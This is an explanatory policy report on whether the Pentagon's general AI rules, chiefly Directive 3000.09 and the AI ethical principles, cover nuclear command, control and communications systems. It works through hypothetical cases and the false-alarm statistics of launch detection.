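# How the Pentagon's general AI policies apply to nuclear command systems

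## What are nuclear command systems, and which Pentagon AI rules might cover them?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links that the United States uses to detect a nuclear attack, advise the president, and send and confirm nuclear orders. It includes an estimated 250 ground, space and airborne systems across the armed services and commands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) is replacing many of these systems. The Congressional Budget Office expects the department to spend $154 billion sustaining and modernising the network between 2025 and 2034.

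New equipment brings new software, and some of it may be artificial intelligence. The Pentagon has general rules for military AI, but it wrote them for the whole force, and it is not obvious that they apply to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 also can't simply be treated as a separate network with its own rules, because although some of its systems serve only the nuclear mission, most also carry conventional military traffic (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*).

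### From the first sensor to the launch crew

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons (officially, "nuclear employment"). No adviser, general or member of Congress has to agree. The rest of the network brings the president warnings and options, then carries out the decision. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the sequence from public documents and interviews with former officials, and most of the timings below come from that study. They are outsiders' estimates of procedures that the government keeps largely secret.

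Warning of a missile attack begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it ignites. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center inside the Pentagon. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom detect an intercontinental missile later, roughly ten minutes into its flight. Much of this process is automated. Software searches the sensor data for signs of a launch and raises an alert when a reading crosses a preset threshold.

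Saltini and colleagues write that an alert requires detection by two independent sensor systems, such as a satellite and a radar. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, says only that two sources using different physical principles help to make an assessment credible. Knight-Boyle writes that a president could hear of an attack within minutes of launch and might respond before any radar data arrived. The second sensor therefore seems to be more a way to raise confidence in a warning than a condition for issuing it.

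Operators then have to work out what the alert means. They combine the sensor data with intelligence, watch automated displays of missile and space events, and hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the readings are sound. For a possible attack on North America, the NORAD commander judges how likely it is to be real. Software calculates each missile's path, probable impact point and the time left, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls the present arrangement semi-automated because machines do the detection and tracking while people interpret the results.

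If the threat looks credible, officers add increasingly senior people to a conference call until it reaches the president, though in a massive surprise attack they would probably skip the intermediate stages. The STRATCOM commander is likely to brief the president on the strike options. Planners have prepared these in advance, and a military aide who is always near the president carries them in a briefcase called the "football". The president can also decide to do nothing or ask STRATCOM for a new option, though in a crisis its planners would have time to build only a small one. Saltini and colleagues list software at STRATCOM and NORAD that helps at this step too, by setting out options and their consequences for leaders who are short of time.

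They would have very little time. A missile from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes, after subtracting time for the mechanical steps, to take in the warning, review the options and choose.

To give the order, the president proves their identity by reading out a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The command centre turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, that contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes to unlock the weapons. The centre could send this message about a minute after the president speaks. Software with pre-programmed formats composes the message, but only after a person has made the decision.

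Finally, the crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. Missile crews on land enter the number of the strike plan into launch computers, which aim the missiles, and then turn their keys together. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles, and two of the five crews are enough to launch. Land-based missiles could leave about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall them after launch.

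The president can also start the sequence by ordering a first strike when no attack is under way. Sensors and alerts then matter much less, and there is little time pressure. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that the command centre would use the extra time to ask questions and call a conference of advisers.

Software already helps at every step, but it is harder to say how much of it is AI in the current sense. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the Pentagon has begun to add advanced AI. Their evidence is STRATCOM's stated plans and the work OpenAI and Anthropic have done with the national nuclear laboratories, neither of which shows that a model is in use inside a warning centre. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the department's adoption of AI, with some activity in NC3 cybersecurity.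 Their account is later and fits the public evidence better.

### Deciding and informing

One step in this sequence is the president's decision on whether to use a nuclear weapon. Earlier steps inform that decision, and later steps carry it out. A rule that reserves the decision for a person may place no limit on what machines do in the other steps.

The usual example of human judgement in nuclear matters comes from 1983, when a Soviet computer system reported an American missile launch and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and did not pass it up. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they ask for a "human in the loop". Yet Petrov had no authority to launch anything; his role was to inform the people above him. Had the Soviet Union replaced him with a program that forwarded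 the alarm directly to the leadership, humans would still have decided whether to fire, and a rule that covered only that decision would not have been broken.

The same thing could happen with newer technology. A program could merge satellite and radar data incorrectly and display an attack with high confidence. The president would still decide, but with only a few minutes and no practical way to check the raw signals. Agahi similarly worries that AI may be good at spotting a launch but poor at interpreting the political and military context that shows whether it is a threat, so its assessments could steer a decision while leaving out important uncertainties.

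Government commitments to human control differ in how much they cover. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). The 2022 wording covers a job like Petrov's, which informs the decision, but the 2024 wording does not clearly cover it.

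Some programs are hard to classify as either informing a decision or making one. A program that picks which three strike options appear on a screen, and in what order, does not choose among them, but it has already narrowed the president's choice. The Pentagon's terms add to the difficulty. Its list of NC3 functions defines "decision-making" as assessment, review and consultation about a possible use of nuclear weapons, and most of that is informing. Cortino and Murphy also expect the functions to be hard to separate in a real crisis, when leaders have little time to reconcile conflicting reports.

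### The three general instruments

Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", sets requirements for the design, testing, approval and use of weapons with autonomous functions, including weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A deputy secretary of defense issued it in 2012, and a later one signed the current revision in January 2023. It binds only the department's own people. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) calls it the Pentagon's primary policy on autonomous weapons.

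Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the department's AI ethical principles by memorandum in February 2020. Under the principles, the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They are internal policy, not law, and apply to both combat and non-combat uses.

The United States drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department launched it in February 2023 and finalised it that November. Governments that endorse it make a political commitment that is not legally binding.

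### What kind of rule each one is

None of the three is a statute, so the executive branch can change its own position on any of them without asking Congress. The table ranks the kinds of rule that bear on nuclear command from strongest to weakest legal force.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | How easily |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both chambers over a veto | Slowly; defence provisions often wait for the annual defence authorization act |
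| Presidential memorandum | The sitting president | At any time, by signing another |
| Department directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense, sometimes on the president's order | In weeks or months, after internal review |
| Strategy document | The administration in office | By publishing a new edition, or by acting differently |
| Political declaration | The endorsing governments together for the text; each government alone for its own promise | New wording takes negotiation; walking away takes none |

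A statute binds the president as well as the Pentagon. Congress has passed several on nuclear command, including a section of the US Code that requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack. But a high-ranking rule isn't necessarily a strict one, because Congress can also use a statute to state a policy about what "should" happen, which is much weaker than a requirement.

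Presidents use memoranda to direct the departments, within the law, and a sitting president can revoke them. The same is true of the classified guidance on nuclear employment, which each new president keeps or replaces.

Directives rank one level lower. A typical one is the Department of Defense's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control System Support Staff (NSS)* (2013), which set out the duties of a small staff that monitors the nuclear command system. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed it to carry out an earlier presidential directive. It applied to every part of the department, including combatant commands such as STRATCOM. Officials had to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years; otherwise it would lapse after ten. The AI ethical principles belong at about this level, since one secretary adopted them and a later one could withdraw them.

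Strategy documents have less authority than their prominence suggests, and officers look to guidance instead when they need to know what to do. The Pentagon's handbook lists presidential, departmental and military guidance as separate categories, and puts the Nuclear Posture Review in a further group of documents that "describe" US policy, strategy and forces.

### The 2026 presidential memorandum

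The newest general text is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. It is meant to speed up the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies while keeping the chain of command intact, and it has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies are to remove barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. "Adaptation" means fitting commercial and open-source products from a range of suppliers to the mission. "Assurance" requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and forbids any arrangement that would let a company switch off or materially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval. "Accountability" rules out AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and keeps commanders and agency heads answerable for meeting those obligations.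 In the memorandum, Trump also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 and rescinded the previous administration's AI rules for national security. The public text applies to the whole department, including the parts that run NC3, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump called for a classified annex on sensitive matters within 90 days.

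## Does the directive on autonomous weapons cover nuclear command systems?

Directive 3000.09 does not cover most of the nuclear command network, because it governs weapon systems and the network consists mostly of sensors, computers and radios that inform people or carry their orders. The directive does cover some nuclear weapons, and it would probably cover a machine that could choose and launch a nuclear strike with no person involved. It would only set conditions for building and fielding such a machine.

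The current public text of the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not contain the word "nuclear" anywhere in its 24 pages. The directive therefore has no special rule for nuclear weapons and no exemption for them. It binds every part of the department, including the combatant commands, so STRATCOM has to follow it whenever it uses a weapon that meets the definitions. Those definitions are general, and their examples are tanks, aircraft, ships and homing munitions.

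### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to the Congressional Research Service, the sophistication of the software doesn't matter, so old weapons can qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and attack radar transmitters in the early 1990s, as an arguable example. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can stop it, although some of these "operator-supervised" weapons are subject to looser rules.

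A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer towards the target, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. A specific target group has to be a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon set to attack any tank of a certain model would be selecting its own targets, because a model is too general to count as a specific target group.

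Both definitions use the term "weapon system", for which the directive relies on a separate dictionary of military terms. Public editions of that dictionary have defined it broadly, as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. A missile in its silo clearly fits. The underground centre that controls the missile probably fits too, since the crew needs it to launch. A warning radar in Greenland seems to fall outside the definition, because the missile would fly just as well without it. The links that carry launch orders are harder to classify, and the directive contains no guidance on them.

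### What the directive leaves out

The directive has seven exclusions. Four deal with munitions and hardly matter for nuclear command: unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually, mines, and unexploded ordnance. The exclusions for unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities, and systems that are not weapon systems matter much more.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, whether or not people are on board and however autonomous the platforms are. The glossary's definition of remote operation includes space platforms alongside air, land and sea ones, so this exclusion easily covers an early-warning satellite. It also covers an aircraft that carries radios and commanders but no weapons.

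The exclusion for "cyberspace capabilities" is less clear, because the directive doesn't define the phrase. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that the 2012 original had left out cyber systems and that several other policies governed them. Reading the phrase to cover all nuclear command software because it runs on computer networks would also exclude the software in almost any modern weapon, for which the directive has detailed rules. The wording before 2023, which GlobalSpec's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reproduces, was narrower and excluded cyberspace systems "for cyberspace operations". On that reading, the exclusion covers tools that attack or defend networks. It would therefore cover an AI program that protects NC3 from intruders, and cybersecurity is the one part of nuclear command where Scharre and Depp saw AI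 activity.

The 2023 revision also added an exclusion for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This is the most important exclusion in the list for nuclear command, since it makes it harder to argue that the directive covers a program merely because its output influences a decision to use force. The exclusion looks redundant in a directive about weapon systems, and perhaps its drafters only wanted to be explicit.

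### What "appropriate" human judgment means

For the weapons it does cover, the directive's main requirement is a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify a level for any weapon. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between types of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. People can exercise judgment earlier, when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so the directive doesn't require hands-on control.

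Officials sometimes describe the requirement as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule, and the phrase "in the loop" appears nowhere in it. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, had already complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders kept citing this nonexistent requirement.

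The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy promised a human in the loop, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't put that promise into effect. Officials applying the directive to a nuclear weapon could reasonably conclude that only a decision by the president is "appropriate", but the text doesn't require that conclusion.

The directive also requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Its technology and data sources must be transparent and open to audit, and its displays must give operators clear feedback on its status. Several of these requirements would be useful in a missile-warning centre, where officers have minutes to work out whether an alert is real. But they apply to weapons and the people who operate them,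 so a warning program that isn't part of a weapon system doesn't have to meet them.

### The senior review

Autonomous weapons must also pass a review by senior officials, unless they fall into an exempt category. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development, which begins roughly when a programme has finished proving its technology and starts on the weapon itself. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when it becomes available for operational use. For that approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

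Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and limits the consequences of failure. They also require test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the legal review must be complete, and tests must show how the weapon performs under realistic conditions. Tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the department later changes the weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment so much that the original approval no longer covers it, the process starts again.

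Four categories don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

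These weapons still have to meet the directive's standards for testing and human judgment.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The waiver clause doesn't cover the human-judgment requirement. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. This duty also applies under "any successor directive", but if a successor dropped the review, there would be no waivers to report.

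For nuclear command, the most consequential decision may be the earlier one of whether a system counts as a weapon system. The military services and defence agencies submit weapons for review, and a working group of officials advises them on whether a weapon needs it, but only when they ask. Under the directive, acquisition rules must require programme staff to document a finding that a weapon fits an exempt category, but the directive has no matching requirement for a finding that a programme isn't a weapon system. An office could therefore decide on its own that its launch-message software is communications equipment, and the directive wouldn't require it to record that decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the department to make clear who decides whether a review is necessary.

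### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six systems, some real and some hypothetical. Results marked "Text" follow from the directive's wording, while those marked "Inference" need a further assumption, usually about what counts as part of a weapon system.

| System | Does the directive cover it? | Senior review? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that detects missile launches in sensor data | No | No | Text for software on an unarmed satellite; inference for software on the ground |
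| Tool that drafts strike options for the president | Probably not; at most as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | No | Inference |
| Software that routes launch messages | Probably not; at most as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | No | Inference |
| System that could issue a launch order itself | Yes, if it picks the targets and no person acts afterwards; otherwise unclear | Yes in the clear case | Inference |
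| Ballistic missile flying to a preset target | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon system | No | Text, on an ordinary reading of "operator" |
| Uncrewed aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon | Yes | Only if it can select its own targets | Text |

The missile-warning classifier estimates whether a pattern of heat or radar returns is a launch. It doesn't select targets for the United States to attack, and it can't attack anything. The directive could apply, however, if the same program also fed a missile-defence battery. The incoming missile would then be a target for the interceptors, and the directive lists tracking and identifying potential targets among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. The directive could therefore cover the program's missile-defence work but not its nuclear-warning work. This is plausible in a network where most systems serve more than one mission.

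The directive defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement", and the options tool does something very similar when it drafts a strike plan. But an autonomous weapon system must both select and engage targets, and the tool only produces a document. Even if the tool and the missiles counted as a single weapon system, that system would be semi-autonomous, because the president would select the targets by choosing between the options. Either way, the directive would not require a senior review. It also does not address how many options the tool may leave out before the president sees them.

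The broad definition of a weapon system matters most for message routing. A launch crew can't act without a valid order, so the equipment that receives orders could count as something the missile needs to be self-sufficient. On this reading, the system would again be semi-autonomous, because the router doesn't pick targets. The directive would then require testing and protection against tampering, which is sensible for a launch network. On a narrow reading, the router is communications equipment and the directive doesn't cover it. A relay satellite or unarmed relay aircraft isn't covered on any reading.

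A system that could issue a launch order is the hardest case, and whether the directive covers it depends on the details of its design. Suppose a program chooses a strike plan and sends it to missiles that fire without a crew. If the program and the missiles count as one weapon system, that system selects and engages targets with no further human action, so it is an autonomous weapon system and needs both approvals. The reviewers would have to find that it allows appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and it is hard to see how they could. But the directive doesn't rule the system out, so the decision would be theirs.

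Now suppose the program sends its order to human crews, who check the codes and turn their keys. Because people act after the program makes its choice, the system arguably does not operate "without further intervention by an operator". But the crews' job is to authenticate an order and carry it out. If the codes were valid, they would probably have no way to tell that no president had given the order. Under a literal reading of the definition, their key turns would count as human intervention, even though nobody had decided to use nuclear weapons.

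In a third design, human planners choose the targets in advance, and a machine launches the strike when its sensors report nuclear explosions on American soil. Only the moment of launch is automatic, and the directive permits a semi-autonomous weapon to automate the "timing of when to fire". Read literally, the directive would exempt an automatic retaliation system from senior review. The best argument against this reading is that operators must keep control over the decision to select targets "for engagement", and planners who filled in a target list months earlier no longer have that control when the machine fires. The human-judgment requirement would also apply. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to accept the literal reading, but the drafters evidently weren't thinking of a weapon for which the only decision left is when to fire.

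The ballistic missile is a simpler case. It flies to the target in its computer and cannot choose another, which fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive excludes unguided munitions, such as a free-falling nuclear bomb with no guidance, but a ballistic missile steers while its engine burns. The definition of an operator fits less well. It means someone who operates a platform or weapon system, which describes the launch crew better than the president or the planners who drew up the target list. An artillery crew firing at coordinates from headquarters raises the same difficulty, so the definition presumably allows targets to be selected through the chain of command. The requirement to stop an attack or seek more input when something goes wrong is also hard to apply to a missile that nobody can recall.

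The exclusion for unarmed platforms does not cover an uncrewed aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon. If a remote crew selects the target, the aircraft is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. If it is ordered to search a region and attack any mobile missile launcher it finds, it counts as autonomous, because those launchers are a general class of target. Both results would be the same with a conventional weapon. But if the department had already approved the aircraft as an autonomous conventional weapon, giving it a nuclear role would probably change its mission enough to require a new review. The Pentagon has separate nuclear surety rules, which deal with the safety and control of nuclear weapons.

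### No banned weapons and no public reviews

According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz told reporters on the day of the 2023 revision that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that the revision was "not a major policy change". In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service likewise wrote that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy allows the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons.

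Pentagon officials have been much less open about which weapons have gone through the review. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2019 that no weapon was known to have done so. Human Rights Watch recorded that a Pentagon official, asked about this at a January 2023 briefing for civil society groups, declined to comment on individual systems. A spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) much the same answer that September. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

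While the 2012 version was still in force, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that no part of the department had tried to pass the review because it was so demanding. This could be right, but the official answers are also consistent with reviews having taken place that officials won't discuss, and an outsider can't easily tell which is true.

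Congress gets more information. A law passed for fiscal year 2025 requires the secretary to send the defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the following year's act added legal reviews to the report. Even a full report might not cover nuclear command. If the department does not regard warning and communications software as a weapon, that software would never enter the process the report describes.

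### The 2026 rewrite

In NSPM-11, President Trump gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue the updated directive, a deadline of September 3, 2026. The memorandum also requires a yearly review to keep up with changes in AI. It didn't cancel Directive 3000.09, so the 2023 text remains in force until the department replaces it.

The new directive is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the White House defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals* who exercise authority, direction and control. If the drafters carry that definition over, it would be difficult to justify a machine that originates nuclear launch orders, because a program isn't an individual. The definition would be much less restrictive for a program that only advises those individuals.

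Public objections to the rewrite have concentrated on conventional war. On June 12 Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a fast revision could weaken testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Gallego (2026) also warned of friendly fire and of harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights after such an incident, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked six sets of questions, none of them about nuclear weapons, and wanted answers by June 26. He listed targeting recommendations from "AI-enabled decision support systems" separately from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which fits the reading of the options tool given above.

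Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite and told the outlet that the military could be trusted to want reliable weapons, but he also thought it could be useful for Congress to write into law that the decision to use force is a human one. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill for 2027 would put the directive's review process into law.

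A CSIS proposal could change the answer for nuclear command more than anything in Gallego's letter. *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still picture a drone or munition when they read the definition of an autonomous weapon, although the software that directs many drones at once may soon make the important choices. Its main example is Delta, the battle-management system Ukraine uses to coordinate its drones with other sensors and weapons. CSIS would extend the definition to "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands a munition or directs a force. The paper doesn't discuss nuclear command, but its definition is precise enough to apply to the six cases.

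It changes very little. The program that sends orders straight to crewless missiles, already the clear case, would count as a weapon system in its own right, without anyone first having to show that it and the missiles form a single system. The status of the warning classifier, the options tool and the message router would not change, because none of them both selects and engages a target. It would remain doubtful whether the program that sends orders to human crews counts, since the crews still come between it and the weapons.

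Elsewhere in the paper, however, CSIS describes its definition much more broadly, as covering any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". By that standard, the directive would cover all three systems, because a false alarm from the classifier could contribute to a nuclear launch, the options tool could shape one, and the router would deliver the order. But it would also cover a great deal of other software, perhaps including weather forecasting and fuel planning, and the definition itself doesn't support such a wide scope. The Pentagon would have to choose between the definition and this broader description of it.

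CSIS also proposes treating the whole "kill chain", from sensor data to strike, as a weapon system. Applied to nuclear forces, this would join the satellites, warning centres, planning tools, message links and missiles into one large system. As long as the president chose the targets, the system would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. Its developers would still have to meet the directive's standards for realistic testing, clear displays and data sources that staff can audit, which would be a real gain for warning software. The proposal would need more redrafting than CSIS suggests, because CSIS rewrites only the definition of an *autonomous* weapon, while a network with a president making the decision belongs in the semi-autonomous category. The exclusions for unarmed platforms and for systems that are not weapon systems would also have to change.

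In July 2026, Just Security made a more modest request, asking the Pentagon to clarify its existing categories without proposing a replacement definition. One of its questions about target groups is whether a swarm of drones that a commander sends against a particular tank formation may hunt for the tanks one by one if they scatter before it arrives. The nuclear equivalent would be a weapon sent after a mobile missile unit that has dispersed. Another question is where the directive places AI agents that plan and carry out multistep tasks, including agents that propose courses of action to commanders. A clear answer would probably settle the status of the tool that drafts strike options.

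The Pentagon may have answered some of these questions already, but searches of public sources up to early December 2026 turned up no revised directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, describes plans for a new command to run the military's drone efforts, with target dates from that week to October 2027. It doesn't mention a new version of Directive 3000.09, but that is weak evidence that none exists, since the department could have finished a revision without publishing it. By law the secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the public may have to wait longer.

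## Do the Pentagon's AI ethical principles reach nuclear command?

The Pentagon's AI ethical principles apply to nuclear command because they cover the department's AI whether or not it is part of a weapon, and they don't exempt nuclear forces. They also cover most of the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But they set broad aims without measurable standards, and few people at the Pentagon check whether projects meet them.

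### Principles for combat and non-combat AI

The principles come from the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a set of recommendations that a panel of outside advisers to the secretary of defense published in October 2019. The panel had spent a year on public listening sessions, interviews and practical exercises with department leaders. Secretary Esper adopted its five principles the following February, with some changes to the wording. As set out in the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, they commit the Pentagon to AI that is:

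- **Responsible:** personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** "relevant personnel" have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how it was developed and operates, and they can audit its methods, data sources and design documents.
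- **Reliable:** each system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** the department designs each system to fulfil its intended function and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate one that shows unintended behaviour.

The principles cover both combat and non-combat uses, as the board had proposed, so they apply to decision support, meaning software that sorts data, assesses a situation or proposes options for a person who then decides. The board warned that decision aids and planning tools could cause unintended escalation if they interacted with an adversary's systems too fast for people to keep up, and it mentioned the possibility of a "flash war".

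That concern is harder to find in the adopted text. The board's version of "governable" called for a way to shut down systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior", which the department shortened to "unintended behavior". The legal meaning barely changes, since the shorter phrase still covers unintended escalation. But "escalatory" was the only word in the five principles that pointed to the risk of a machine helping to start a war. The department also removed "outcomes" from the things people remain responsible for. Another edit may help nuclear command. The board wanted "technical experts" to understand each system, while the adopted phrase, "relevant personnel", could include the officers who use it.

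None of the five principles mentions nuclear weapons. The board's supporting paper deals with nuclear risk in a footnote that refers readers to four outside studies.

The department turned the principles into a programme called Responsible AI. Its main plan is the 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which contains 64 "lines of effort" to build the tools, processes and resources the principles need. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes it as a plan for the whole department. A toolkit followed in 2023 to help project teams apply the principles. Neither appears to contain a rule for nuclear weapons, so a program that flags missile launches falls under the same five principles as one that predicts when a truck will need repair.

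A project also has to count as AI before the principles apply. According to GAO, the department counts a machine as AI if it can do work that usually takes human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. A trained model that looks for launches in satellite data easily qualifies. Older warning software, which uses preset thresholds, is a borderline case. The board's definition would probably include it, because the board counted hand-written expert systems as AI and said the department had used the term that way for 40 years. A project office could still reasonably call it ordinary software.

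### Could anyone show that a launch detector is reliable?

The first of the six cases in the previous section, a classifier that detects missile launches in sensor data, shows what the principles would require in practice. Suppose the classifier is a machine-learning model that sends its alerts to the officers who assess a possible attack.

To be "reliable", the classifier needs a well-defined use and tests showing that it works for that use. But even a very accurate detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, it would produce on average one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

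Most engineers would be proud of that system, since it gives a false alarm only about once every 27 years. To make an alarm as likely to be real as false, they would have to reduce the rate to one false alarm in roughly 2,700 years. If the classifier examined 100,000 heat signatures a day, it could misread only about one in a billion to achieve even the original rate of one false alarm in 10,000 days.

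These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true daily chance of an attack. The table shows how much the result depends on that chance and on whether a second system must confirm the alarm before anyone treats it as genuine. It assumes that no system misses an attack.

| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of a false alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
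| One system, ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two fully independent systems must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | About 99% |
| Two systems must agree, but a tenth of false alarms fool both | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 9% |
| One system, severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 91% |

A second sensor helps greatly, which is why warning centres want a satellite and a radar to agree. But most of the benefit disappears if the two systems sometimes fail for the same reason. An AI program that merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment could introduce a shared cause of failure even if the sensors stayed independent, and testing each sensor separately would not reveal it.

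The crisis row is also less comforting than it looks. The alarm is more believable only because people already had reason to expect an attack, and the classifier is no more accurate than before. A crisis could also cause more false alarms, for example if more missile tests and military flights produced patterns the classifier had rarely seen. If false alarms became ten times as common, an alarm would be real about half the time.

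In practice, the error rates assumed in the example would be very hard to measure. Nobody has ever attacked the United States with nuclear missiles, so there are no recordings of a real attack to train or test a model on. Space launches and missile tests provide plenty of real data on what a single rocket looks like as it climbs, but much less on what a large attack would look like if the enemy were trying to blind or deceive the sensors. Simulations can supply the missing data, but only for attacks that their designers thought of.

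The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because every day without an attack is a test. But by a standard statistical rule, testers would need about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one day in 10,000. Running ten copies of the classifier at once wouldn't make this ten times faster, because they would all be monitoring the same sky. Engineers could replay archived data, but the archive covers a limited period, and they may already have used much of it for training. A significant change to the model would also weaken the earlier evidence.

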